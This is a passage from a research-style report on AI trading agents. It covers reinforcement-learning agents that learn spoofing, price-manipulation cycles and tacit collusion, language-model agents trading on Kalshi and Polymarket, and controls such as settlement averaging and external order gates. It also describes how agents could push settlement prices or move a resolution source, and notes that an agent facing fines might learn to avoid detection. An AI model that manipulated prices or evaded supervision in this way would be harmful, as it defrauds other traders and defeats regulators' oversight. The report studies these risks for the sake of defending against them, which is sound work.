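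Real markets already make some use of reinforcement learning. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, note that the SEC has approved an order type based on it for Nasdaq.

### Spoofing as one of the options

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early experiment, included manipulation among the actions its agent could choose. It modelled spoofing, in which a trader places a large order without meaning to trade, waits for the price to react and cancels it. SEBI accuses Mansi of something similar in India's closing auction.

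The trader in this model wants to build up a holding of two contracts in a rising market, but at one point on the way nobody will trade with her. Spoofing moves that obstacle. From one starting position, a spoofer reaches the target in two steps and an honest trader in four. When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most positions. It was no longer a best choice when the cost of every manipulative action rose from 1 to 4.53 to represent a fine. It remained one when spoofing worked only half the time, or only one time in ten.

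In a separate simulation on share index prices, spoofing earned 7.68% on average over 92 days, compared with 6.85% for honest trading. This gap is small relative to the variation between periods, which was about six percentage points. The experiment shows when spoofing is profitable, but it provides little evidence about whether agents can discover it, because Martínez-Miranda and colleagues assumed that spoofing works and calculated the best policy from the known rules of their model.

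### A profitable round trip

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) excludes spoofing and lets its agent only buy and sell. The agent starts with no shares, trades for 21 steps and must finish with none. An order of size v permanently moves the price by θv^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale. The agent also pays κv extra per unit, so trading quickly costs more. In the experiments, θ is 0.0001, κ is 0.0003 and δ is 0.1.

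Because δ is so far below 1, an order six times as large moves the price only 20% further. A trader can therefore raise the price with many small purchases and then sell everything in a few large orders that lower it much less. By the formula in the paper, the best plan with one buying speed and one selling speed buys 0.18 units in each of the first 18 steps and sells 1.10 in each of the last three. The purchases raise the price by 0.00152, the sales lower it by 0.00030, and the expected profit is 0.0010. If impact were linear (δ = 1), the expected profit on any round trip would be (θ/2 − κ) times the sum of the squared orders, which is always a loss with these costs.

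Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of finding such a plan from limited data. The conventional way is to record some ordinary purchases made at a steady pace, estimate θ, δ and κ from them, and compute the best plan. The alternative was a learning agent that used deep deterministic policy gradient, a method with two neural networks, one to choose the size of each order and the other to estimate its long-run reward. The agent saw only the price, the time and its own holding, and trained on 500 simulated runs. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test runs, in units of 0.0001, at three levels of random price movement.

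| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan found by computer, true parameters known | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Best two-speed plan, true parameters known | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Learning agent, 500 practice runs | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Fitted model, 500 purchases | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Fitted model, 5,000 purchases | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |

In the two calmer markets the agent's profit was small but statistically reliable. The fitted model did badly because its estimates were poor. At a volatility of 0.003, it estimated δ from 500 purchases as 0.79 instead of 0.1. The fitted model earned more than the agent only in the calmest market, and only with ten times as much data.

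The highest volatility is the most realistic because Tsaknaki and colleagues took it from Microsoft's shares. At that level, no method made a profit that they could distinguish from luck, even with the true parameters. The best plan's result varied by about 0.28 from run to run, so a trader would need roughly 60,000 round trips to be confident that an average profit of 0.0023 was not luck.

The agent also discovered less than the table suggests. It bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one, because the rules required it to end with no holdings. The best plan of this kind has an expected profit of 0.0005, which is what the agent earned in the calmer markets. So it learned how aggressively to buy but did not discover the final sale, and it missed the better plan of selling over three steps.

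The reward at each step, as the paper writes it, counts a purchase as income. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. Pushing the price down is as profitable in this market as pushing it up, but the agent was responding partly to the reward for each step, so this is an imperfect test of an agent rewarded only for profit.

### Repeated cycles against a crowd

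In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) gave their agent other traders to exploit. The agent plays a large institution in a market with 20,000 small investors. Of these, 70% tend to buy after the price has risen over five days and sell after it has fallen, while the rest trade at random. Each day the price also drifts about 1% of the way back towards a fundamental value of 15 yuan. The institution may trade with itself to raise the price.

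Zhou and colleagues trained the agent by evolutionary search. They tried 40 versions of a small neural network at a time, used the best scores to choose the next 40, and repeated this 800 times. Over 2,000 trading days, the trained agent went through 8 to 11 cycles. A typical cycle had 26 days of heavy buying, 38 days of pushing the price up partly through trades with itself, 130 days of gradual selling and 28 days of waiting. The agent's total return averaged 37.7%, or about 4% a year. Buying and holding lost 33.4%, and simple rules that followed or opposed the trend lost a little.

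The main training seems to have included a bonus for completing cycles, which would make the cycles unsurprising. In a more informative rerun, the agent's only reward was its final return, and it still produced 6 to 11 cycles. The cycles also persisted when Zhou and colleagues removed the price effect of the agent's trades with itself, and the return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%.

Price impact in this market grows with the square root of order size, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. To find out why the cycles persist, Zhou and colleagues reduced the market to two equations, one for the price and one for the institution's holding, and replaced the trained network with a fixed trading rule. With square-root impact, the cycles sustain themselves once the institution's capital exceeds about 1.3% of the value of the tradable shares. With linear impact, they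 die out because small orders move the price too little to overcome its drift back to fundamental value.

This supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The equations explain why the swings continue, but not why they make money. The swings are almost as large when the equations contain no crowd, even though the institution then has nobody to profit from. The trained agent also made money with less capital than the swings require. Zhou and colleagues are inconsistent about the small investors as well. Their abstract says that linear impact makes a market without the institution stable, but their main text says that it can make that market unstable.

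The shape of impact matters in both experiments because the agent has no other source of profit. If Tsaknaki and colleagues had used a square-root impact function (δ = 0.5) and kept their other parameters, the best two-speed plan would have earned about one-nineteenth as much.

### Speculators that learn not to compete

Agents can also profit by jointly learning to trade less. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and each unit that either of them buys raises the price by one cent. The table shows what each can earn.

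| | Units each buys | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 | $6.67 | $1,111 each |
| Both hold back | 250 | $5.00 | $1,250 each |
| One cheats | 375 and 250 | $6.25 | $1,406 for the cheat, $938 for the other |

Both speculators earn more if they both hold back, but each is tempted to trade more. Human traders would normally need an agreement to resist that temptation. When the speculators hold back, the price reflects less of what they know, and the rest of the market loses.

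Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced the speculators with Q-learning agents in a more complex market with a market maker, random traders and long-term investors. The agents often earned more than competing traders would, without agreeing or communicating. Goldstein explains that this happened in two ways, depending on the amount of random trading. When there was little, the agents learned that others traded aggressively after a large price move, so cheating was unprofitable. In the example, a price rise of $6.25 instead of $5.00 would reveal the cheating.

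When there was a lot of random trading, no agent could read the price that way, but profits were again above the competitive level because of a learning error. An agent that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck lowered its estimate of that trade's value and stopped trying it, so it never found out that the trade was usually profitable. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity. At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism operated and the agents competed.

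Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, which matters for the law. But if prices carry less information because two programs learned to hold back, other investors are just as badly off as if there had been an agreement.

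A more technical doubt is whether the result depends on crude algorithms. Lillo and Macrì (2026), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, review studies of product pricing that trace apparent collusion to poor exploration, and one in which more sophisticated algorithms did not collude. But in their own experiment, two agents with neural networks, each selling the same asset, ended up close to the plan that was best for both. Competing sellers would have hurried to sell before the other's orders lowered the price. The result held at levels of volatility the agents had not trained on.

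The artificial-stupidity mechanism doesn't always help the agents. The ECB studied Q-learning investors who could redeem their shares in a fund. Each default they experienced lowered the value they placed on staying invested, so they withdrew too often. They all made this mistake, and none of them profited from it.

### Planning agents and trend followers

Basic Q-learning reacts to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji later studied agents that also plan, by predicting how today's trades will change the market tomorrow. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with investors who buy when prices rise, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs who would correct a wrong price but have limited means. The leveraged funds of February 2018 were an extreme case of the first group, because a formula required them to buy after a rise.

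When trend following is strong, the planning agents respond to good news by buying together, which pushes the price beyond what the news justifies. Trend followers buy too, and the agents then sell to them as the price comes back down. Goldstein's slides call the reversal crash-like. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presents this as a way for informed AI speculators to manipulate trend followers.

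This kind of coordination should be harder than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each speculator would like to sell before the others do. And if the bubble stays small, the others can take little away from a speculator who didn't join in. According to Dou, the agents overcame both problems, again without communicating, by using rules that depend on a sequence of price triggers.

Goldstein charts the resulting price path but gives no figures for the profits or the size of the bubbles, so it is hard to judge how much damage such agents could do. The researchers built in the module that lets the agents plan ahead, but the agents discovered for themselves what to use it for.

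### An experiment with a settlement price

None of these experiments gives the agent a contract that pays out at a settlement price. The agent in Tsaknaki and colleagues' market must finish with no position. The agent in Zhou and colleagues' market earns the total return on its portfolio, which gives it some reason to hold the price up on the last day, but this incentive is minor over 2,000 days of trading.

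A learning agent should discover manipulation more easily when it holds contracts that settle on the market price. In the simple model of a push before settlement, impact is linear and the price returns to its starting point afterwards, so a trader without contracts can only lose by moving it. All the profit comes from the contracts, so the agent doesn't need nonlinear impact or trend-following traders to make manipulation profitable.

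A researcher could turn that model into an experiment. At the start of each run, the simulator would give the agent a random number of cash-settled contracts, N, between 1,000 long and 1,000 short. The agent would then trade the underlying for 60 steps, with the last ten as the settlement window. It would observe N, the time, the price and its holding, but not the settlement formula. Its only reward would be the money it had after the contracts paid out and it had closed its position at the original price. The benchmarks for N = 1,000 and an impact of one cent per unit follow.

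| Settlement rule | Purchase | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Last price | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Average over the window, with impact that lasts until the end | 1,000, as the window opens | $5,000 |
| Average over the window, with half of the remaining impact fading in each quarter of it | 500, spread evenly | $597 |
| Any rule, but no contracts | 0 | $0 |

The $597 is the most that buying at an even pace can earn. A better-timed plan might earn more, so the researcher would need to search for the best one by computer, as Tsaknaki and colleagues did. If contracts settled at the last price, an agent that had discovered the rule would buy about 1,000 units when it was long 1,000 contracts, sell about 500 when it was short 500, and not trade when it held none. The researcher could then switch the rule from the last price to an average and count how many runs the agent needed to adjust.

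An agent should learn quickly under the last-price rule because even a small purchase is profitable. Buying 100 units earns $950. If other traders move the price by about $5 during a typical run, the value of the contracts varies by about $5,000, and the agent would need roughly 110 tries to distinguish the $950 from luck. The round trip that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied needed about 60,000 tries at realistic volatility.

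Manipulation would be harder for an agent to discover with a binary contract. If the price is $3 short of the threshold, buying 100 or 200 units costs money and wins nothing unless the price happens to rise the rest of the way. An agent might therefore stop trying to push the price up before it had tried the 300 units that work. The same learning error kept Dou and colleagues' agents from trading aggressively, and here it would protect the market from manipulation.

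### Simulations and real markets

Goldstein argues that results like these carry over to real markets unusually well. People may behave differently because they are in a laboratory, but a trading algorithm does not. This is a good argument about the agent, but the researcher also invents the rest of the simulated market. In their slides, Dou and colleagues describe their work more modestly as a proof of concept.

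The most serious objection is that a simulator holds price impact fixed and lets the agent practise for free. Real impact changes from day to day, and an agent learning with real money would lose money on its mistakes and might stop long before it found anything profitable. The objection is weaker for settlement windows because they repeat on a schedule. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract settled 288 times a day, so an agent could have made 500 attempts in less than two days. Optiver's traders learned within a few weeks what size of position worked.

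Real opponents also adapt. The small investors in Zhou and colleagues' market do not learn, even though the institution sells to them at the top nine times. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding competing institutions and investors who learn. In the settlement model, a single opponent with an equal and opposite position removes the profit, and Optiver's traders planned to stop on days when they saw such an opponent. But some traders cannot adapt, including a fund whose formula fixes its orders and a holder who must sell before delivery. An agent trained against investors who never learn is a reasonable guide to what might happen to these traders.

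Supervision is the remaining defence, and Fortune (2025) reports that the SEC is developing AI tools to detect unusual trading. The 2015 spoofing model suggests that penalties can work, but every manipulative action in that model incurred the fine. If a supervisor caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect. An agent trained in a simulator without a supervisor would not learn about fines, and one trained with fines for detected manipulation might learn to avoid detection.

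Evidence would also be harder to find. Goldstein points out that regulators have relied on proof of communication or intent, and the CFTC's case against Optiver drew on emails and recorded calls. A learning agent like those in these experiments leaves a record of its orders but no messages explaining them. Zhang's test is whether the trades would still make sense if the trader held no contracts, which does not depend on messages. The test is easier to apply to a program than to a person, because a firm can rerun the same trained agent with N set to zero and see whether it still buys.

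## Language-model agents and contracts that settle on written rules

A learning agent can fail to discover that pushing a price is profitable, because on a binary contract a push that stops short of the threshold earns nothing. A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to read, decide and place orders, doesn't need trial and error because it can read the contract, which states the threshold and names the source that decides the outcome. But some contracts pay out on a sentence that careful readers interpret differently, and the price of those contracts then depends on which interpretation prevails.

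### Who decides whether an event happened

Event contracts, which pay $1 or nothing, settle according to written rules. A price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance of "Yes". Moran and colleagues explain that a contract expires at a set time or once the outcome is known, and that most venues judge the outcome in-house. At Kalshi, a US exchange, a staff member decides whether the facts satisfy the rule, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

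Polymarket leaves disputes to holders of a crypto token called UMA. Somebody posts a bond and proposes an answer, which stands unless a challenger also posts a bond. If the dispute continues, token holders vote, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they have staked. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens, so voters have a reason to vote the way they expect the majority to, regardless of what they think happened.

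Disputes are rare but involve large sums. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 disputes among 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025, or 0.4%. The disputed events had a combined trading volume of $972 million.

According to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, the Wall Street Journal found that the people who voted on contested bets had often placed those bets themselves. Galaxy (2026), citing the same investigation, reports that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result.

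Two venues can also judge the same event differently. At the 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during Bad Bunny's halftime show but had no microphone. Polymarket ruled that she had performed. Kalshi, where traders had exchanged more than $47.3 million on who would perform, interpreted its own terms more conservatively, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### Zelenskyy's suit

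One Polymarket contract would pay out if the Ukrainian president was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The deciding source was "a consensus of credible reporting". *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket "Zelenskyy Suit" Market*, a complaint about the result, quotes this wording.

In June Volodymyr Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. According to DL News, traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that the rule depended on what the media believed, and that the media had widely called the outfit a suit. Their opponents said the jacket was too stylised, and the outfit had no tie and was not a matching set. The token holders voted three times.

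| Dispute | Winning answer | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% |
| 4 July | No | 93.25% |

The contract settled at "No" on 8 July with a volume of $242 million, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Volume counts a share again each time somebody resells it, so the losses were smaller. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* found that more than 57% of the trading, about $138 million, took place in the last six days. By then the period had ended and the photographs were public, so traders were betting on how token holders would read the word "suit".

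An agent that had only the rule and the newspapers could reasonably have bought "Yes". But UMA had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, so an agent that looked up past rulings would have had good reason to stay out.

UMA later allowed only parties on an approved list to propose outcomes. Critics quoted in The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* thought more explicit rules would help more. The next large dispute supports their view, because it depended on the rule's wording.

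### Strategy's 32 bitcoins

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for buying bitcoin and never selling. A Polymarket contract would pay out if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026. Under the contract's rule, the main sources were information from the company and blockchain data.

On 1 June Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 of its more than 843,000 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. The price of "Yes" jumped from 10 cents to about 80, and one trader bought about 700,000 shares at around 76 cents. At 1:00 p.m. Polymarket added a note to the contract's page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of "Yes" fell below one cent within seconds.

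Challengers twice disputed a proposal to settle at "No" on a contract with $301 million in volume, each time with a bond of about $750. On 3 June, 98.6% of the voting power backed "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Two contracts in the same series, with deadlines on 30 June and 31 December, settled at "Yes" without a dispute.

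Galaxy called the note a retroactive rule change. Under the original text, the outcome depended on whether Strategy had sold, while the note made it depend on whether anyone could confirm a sale by the deadline. Galaxy owned "Yes" shares, but the wording supports its reading. The best argument for "No" is that a contract can't settle on information that did not exist when it ended, but the original rule contained no such condition.

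An agent has to estimate both the probability e that the event happened and the probability r that the deciders will rule "Yes" if it did. If they rule "No" whenever it did not happen, a "Yes" share is worth e × r dollars. In this dispute, Strategy's filing raised e almost to 1, so a buyer at 76 cents needed r to be above 0.76 to expect a profit. According to Galaxy, UMA voters have never overturned one of Polymarket's notes, so r depended mostly on what Polymarket would write next. Hyperliquid's traders faced the same problem with the JELLY contract, where the platform's validators replaced the price.

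Such disputes are becoming more common. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets from January to early June 2026, more than in all of 2025. Later in June, an interim agreement between the US and Iran led to a dispute over a contract that required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that the contract had $345 million in volume and that nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

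### Six models with $10,000 each

The most detailed public test of language-model agents trading real money ran from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. Each model received prices, settlement rules and its own results every 15 to 45 minutes. It could search the web and keep notes, but could put no more than 15% of its account into one market. Nobody overrode individual trades. The models also traded real money on Polymarket from 9 February.

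| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi | Settled positions that won | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% | no trades |

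All six models lost money on Kalshi. Newer models have since replaced them, so their returns are a poor guide to what an agent would earn today. A follow-up with four newer models lasted three days and used simulated money. GPT-5.4 came out ahead on Kalshi in that test, but it made only five trades there.

The contest also mainly tested weather forecasting. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi were in weather markets, and Zhang and colleagues identify wrong weather forecasts as the largest source of losses. A contract on New York's highest temperature leaves much less to interpret than one on a suit. The suggested procedure included checking which side wins under which conditions, but the results do not distinguish losses caused by misread rules from those caused by bad forecasts.

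The small losses on Polymarket, where models chose their own markets, are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compare them with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. But according to their table, the Kalshi accounts lost only about 10% of their starting money after 14 February, so the real difference was probably smaller. The models also traded less on Polymarket, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

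### Good forecasts that lose money

An agent can forecast better than the market, read the settlement rule correctly and still lose money. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, describe a leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades. Every agent lost money, partly because of fees and thin order books, even though several had forecast more accurately than the market's prices. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed past Kalshi markets and found that careless trading can lose money through fees and settlement losses, though the only language model they tested was the small GPT-4.1 nano.

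The size of each bet also matters. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an event has three possible outcomes, and trading is free.

| Outcome | Price | Forecast | True chance | Kelly bet | "Proper" bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.80 | 64% | 10% | buy 0.8 | sell 0.32 |
| B | $0.10 | 32% | 10% | buy 3.2 | buy 0.44 |
| C | $0.10 | 4% | 80% | buy 0.4 | sell 0.12 |

The forecast is poor, with squared errors that add up to 0.918, but the market prices are worse, at 0.980. The Kelly criterion, a standard betting formula, spreads $1 over the outcomes in proportion to the forecast. This returns only 72 cents on average, because the formula assumes the forecast is correct.

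The "proper" bet trades twice the difference between forecast and price, and earns 14 cents on average. Its expected profit before costs is the market's squared error, minus the forecaster's, plus the squared distance between the two forecasts: 0.980 − 0.918 + 0.078 = 0.14. The last term is never negative, so a forecaster with a lower squared error than the market always has a positive expected profit, and a forecaster with a slightly higher one can too.

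Gu and colleagues then had an agent trade with real money on Kalshi for a month and called its returns very encouraging. One month is a short test, and one of the researchers works for Kalshi, which earns fees from trading. The researchers also excluded contracts with underspecified rules, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a dispute like Strategy's.

### How well models apply a written rule

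*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) treats forecasting and resolution as separate tasks. A forecaster must attach sound probabilities to uncertain events, while a resolver must decide whether something that has already happened meets stated criteria, which is closer to fact-checking. A trader in a disputed contract needs a third skill, predicting how someone else will resolve it.

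Wen and colleagues tested five language models on the resolver's task, using 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that had since settled. They gave the models web access and asked each one three times to apply the rules, using only information from before the token holders' decision. DeepSeek V3.1's majority answer matched the final ruling in 232 cases, or 89.6%. Qwen Max matched 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 228. The other two models, both versions of the older GPT-4o, did worse.

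There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores, which look high for disputed contracts. First, the models had web access, and by the time of a final vote the expected answer is often clear from the market price. On the afternoon of the last vote on the Strategy contract, "No" traded at about 99.7 cents. A model that found the price could copy it, and a trader who bought at that price would earn almost nothing. Second, the models were scored against the token holders' ruling, so a model that followed the original text of the Strategy contract would have been marked wrong.

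Wen and colleagues also tested whether four models could identify, from the rule text and dates alone, which contracts would end in dispute. On 1,098 contracts, half of them disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mostly from messy events and that the clarity of the rule is not decisive. The suit contract suggests that the event and the rule's wording combine to cause disputes. The word "suit" is clear enough until someone wears an outfit that only partly matches it, and a model can't predict from the rule's text whether that will happen.

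UMA's AI system, the Optimistic Truth Bot, already proposes answers for settling these contracts. In *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%*, Morgan describes it as reducing human work while people can still dispute its answers. The 95% accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because when only 0.4% of events end in dispute, a bot could get every disputed one wrong and still be right more than 99% of the time.

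### Misreading the rule, or moving the source

An agent trading these contracts can forecast the event well but still fail because it misjudges the settlement rule. Another failure is to understand the rule so well that it influences the source that decides the outcome.

The documented victims of the first failure are human traders. The trader who paid 76 cents for "Yes" on Strategy was right about the bitcoin sale and thought he had found free money. An agent that followed the news and bought within seconds of the filing would have made the same mistake faster, and many copies of one model would probably have made it at the same time.

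The second failure has also occurred, but no one has traced a case to a language-model agent. Dai and colleagues found wallets that profited when late orders on Binance pushed Bitcoin's price across the threshold of Polymarket's five-minute contract. The UMA voters who rule on their own bets influence the deciding source more directly, because their votes are that source. In both cases the records show wallets, which could belong to a person or a program.

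*Prediction Arena* could not have produced such a case, because its agents could use only approved tools and their positions were too small to move prices. That was a sensible precaution with real money, but it meant that the contest measured how well agents forecast and trade, not what they would do if they could change a result.

From a contract's text and an estimate of price impact, a language model could work out how much it would have to buy to push the price across the threshold, without first losing money on trial purchases. None of these trading tests measured whether today's models would then place the orders.

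Some contracts depend on a source that is easier to change than Bitcoin's price. In early December 2026 traders were disputing a Polymarket contract on whether bitcoins would move from wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor. The rule relies on the firm Arkham to identify his wallets. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that challengers had disputed two proposals to settle it as "Yes". No tampering is reported, but a mistaken or altered label could decide such a contract without any change in who owns the coins.

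A model that settles contracts by searching the web has a similar weakness, because anyone can publish a web page. Wen and colleagues did not test whether planted articles would change their models' answers.

### How far agents trade on their own

The public record of language-model agents trading real money consists mostly of small experiments. *Prediction Arena* put $60,000 into its Kalshi accounts, and Gu and colleagues' trial lasted a month. Private use is probably much wider, since a trader needs only an account and a connection to use a prediction market, but it can't be identified from wallet addresses. The drop in crypto liquidations during AI outages is at most indirect evidence that some traders already depend on these models.

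Professional traders at large firms do not expect to hand over trading to agents soon. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 20 November 2026), they cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in that prediction. Their point about relationships is strongest for negotiated trades and weak for an exchange's order book, where neither side knows who the other is. The worry about rogue agents applies to both, and firms that share it have reason to limit what an agent may trade, however good its forecasts are.

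## Controls on automated trading and who answers for it

Traders who worry about rogue agents can limit their own software. An exchange can protect everyone at once by changing the settlement rule so that traders profit less from moving the price, but each change makes the contract less useful to some traders who never meant to move the price.

### Changing the settlement rule

A longer averaging window reduces the effect of a late push on the settlement price, and both Polymarket and India's regulator chose an average in 2026. But averaging creates a mismatch for a fund that values its shares at the close and hedges them with futures.

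Suppose an index moves randomly, typically by 1% over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The typical gap between its average price over a window and its price at the end of the window is then about 58% (1/√3) of its typical move during the window. The table compares this gap, for a $1 billion hedge, with the profit of the trader in the simple model of a push, who holds 1,000 contracts and raises the price for only the last ten seconds.

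| Settlement window | Typical mismatch on a $1 billion hedge | Profit from a ten-second push |
|---|---|---|
| Last price | none | $5,000 |
| One minute | $290,000 | $139 |
| Five minutes | $650,000 | $6 |
| Thirty minutes | $1.6 million | 15 cents |

Averaging the settlement price over one minute provides nearly all the protection against a short burst of trading. Extending the average to 30 minutes helps mainly against someone who can afford to keep pushing the price, as SEBI accuses Jane Street of doing.

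An exchange can also discard extreme prices. If it takes one reading a second for a minute and drops the ten highest and ten lowest, a ten-second push disappears from the result. The effect of real news that arrives ten seconds before the end disappears too, so the contract pays out at a price the market has already left. If a trader pushes for 20 seconds, ten of the 40 remaining readings are high, and a quarter of the push reaches the settlement price, compared with a third under a plain average.

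Combining several venues has a similar weakness. If a coin trades at $100 on five exchanges and somebody pushes it to $110 on one, the mean rises to $102 and the median stays at $100. If he pushes it to $110 on three, the mean is $106 and the median is $110. The median therefore blocks an attack on one or two exchanges but passes on an attack on three in full, and the attacker can choose the three with the fewest orders. Weighting by volume reduces the influence of thinly traded exchanges, but a trader can inflate volume by trading with himself.

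A random closing time, as in India's auction, makes false orders risky. A trader who places one at the start of the auction's last two minutes and cancels it seven seconds later runs a 6% risk that the auction ends first and the order trades. Copthall also cancelled its last bids after seven seconds, but before the random period began, so it ran no such risk. A random close has no effect on orders that a trader is willing to fill.

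A ban on cancelling would stop false orders altogether, but it would also bind traders who placed their orders in good faith. If a fund entered an order to buy at any price and one large bidder then drove up the indicative price, the fund would have to pay the inflated price. Such funds would switch to limit orders or stay away, leaving fewer orders to absorb the next large bid. A cut-off a few minutes before the close is a reasonable compromise, and India's new timetable has one for market orders.

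Position limits reduce the profit from pushing the price instead of raising the cost of doing so. In the simple model, that profit grows with the square of the number of contracts held, so halving the largest permitted position removes three-quarters of the maximum profit. The WTI limits that the CFTC adopted in 2020 fall from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the last three days of trading. But 2,200 contracts were enough for Optiver to influence the crude oil market, and it ended the day with no net position. These limits can constrain a large holder, but they will not constrain a trader who profits by selling first and settling later. They also make holders exit by a publicly known date, although lowering the limit in steps spreads out the exits.

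### Limits outside the agent

A firm that lets an agent trade can place a separate program between the agent and the exchange. The program keeps its own count of positions, checks every order and rejects any that would break a limit. The agent must not be able to edit or restart the program. A limit that exists only in a language model's instructions is weaker, because the model may misread it.

Most such gates check the size and price of each order, which is too narrow for settlement. It matters more how much of the trading in the settlement window comes from the agent, and how many contracts it holds that pay out on the settlement price. A cap of 10% of window volume would have stopped Amaranth's selling on all three expiry days in 2006, when its share was between 14% and 19%. But Amaranth's own traders wanted the price to fall and would have lifted the cap, so a gate can protect the market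 from the agent but not from a firm that wants to move the price.

The gate's own rules can be wrong. A price check that rejects every order priced below zero would have repeated the brokers' failure of April 2020. If an order reduces a position, a good gate checks only that its size is sensible and then lets it through.

Leaving every contract several days before expiry is the simplest protection against forced trades, but it means paying to roll into a later month, and if many firms choose the same exit date, they will all be trading at once. It also doesn't protect against a faulty mark price, which can trigger a liquidation on any day.

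Tests should start from the contract's terms. The tester lists every state the terms permit, even if it has never occurred: a price of zero, a negative price, a trading halt that lasts through the settlement window, an auction with one bidder, a price source that publishes nothing, a trade that the exchange later cancels. The tester then runs the agent in each state. This takes time, and the firm has to repeat it whenever a rule changes.

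Knight Capital, an American broker, suffered the best-known failure after a rule change. The New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for retail orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code to take part. An engineer failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, where the new orders activated an old function that bought and sold without stopping. In 45 minutes Knight made four million trades and lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that the account involved had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders.

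A kill switch would have prevented most of Knight's loss, because each new trade added to it, but it can do harm near a contract's expiry. Switching off an agent at 2:10 p.m. on 20 April 2020 would have cancelled its orders but left it holding its May oil contracts, which settled at minus $37.63 twenty minutes later. A kill switch therefore also needs a plan for closing the agent's remaining positions and a person to carry it out.

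Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall called for stop limits and a kill switch on trading agents in May 2024, when he was an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. But stop limits cap a firm's losses by making it trade, and many firms with similar limits will sell at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* says more generally that controls at each firm can reduce the risks of AI agents, but weaknesses shared by widely used models could still affect the whole system.

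### The trades that the London Metal Exchange cancelled

Tests and limits are based on the assumption that a completed trade will stand. On 7 March 2022 nickel for delivery in three months closed at about $48,000 a tonne on the London Metal Exchange (LME). Early the next morning the price more than doubled in little over an hour and passed $100,000, as traders with short positions bought contracts back. Tsingshan, a Chinese producer, held the largest short position. The LME stopped trading at 8:15 a.m. and cancelled every trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

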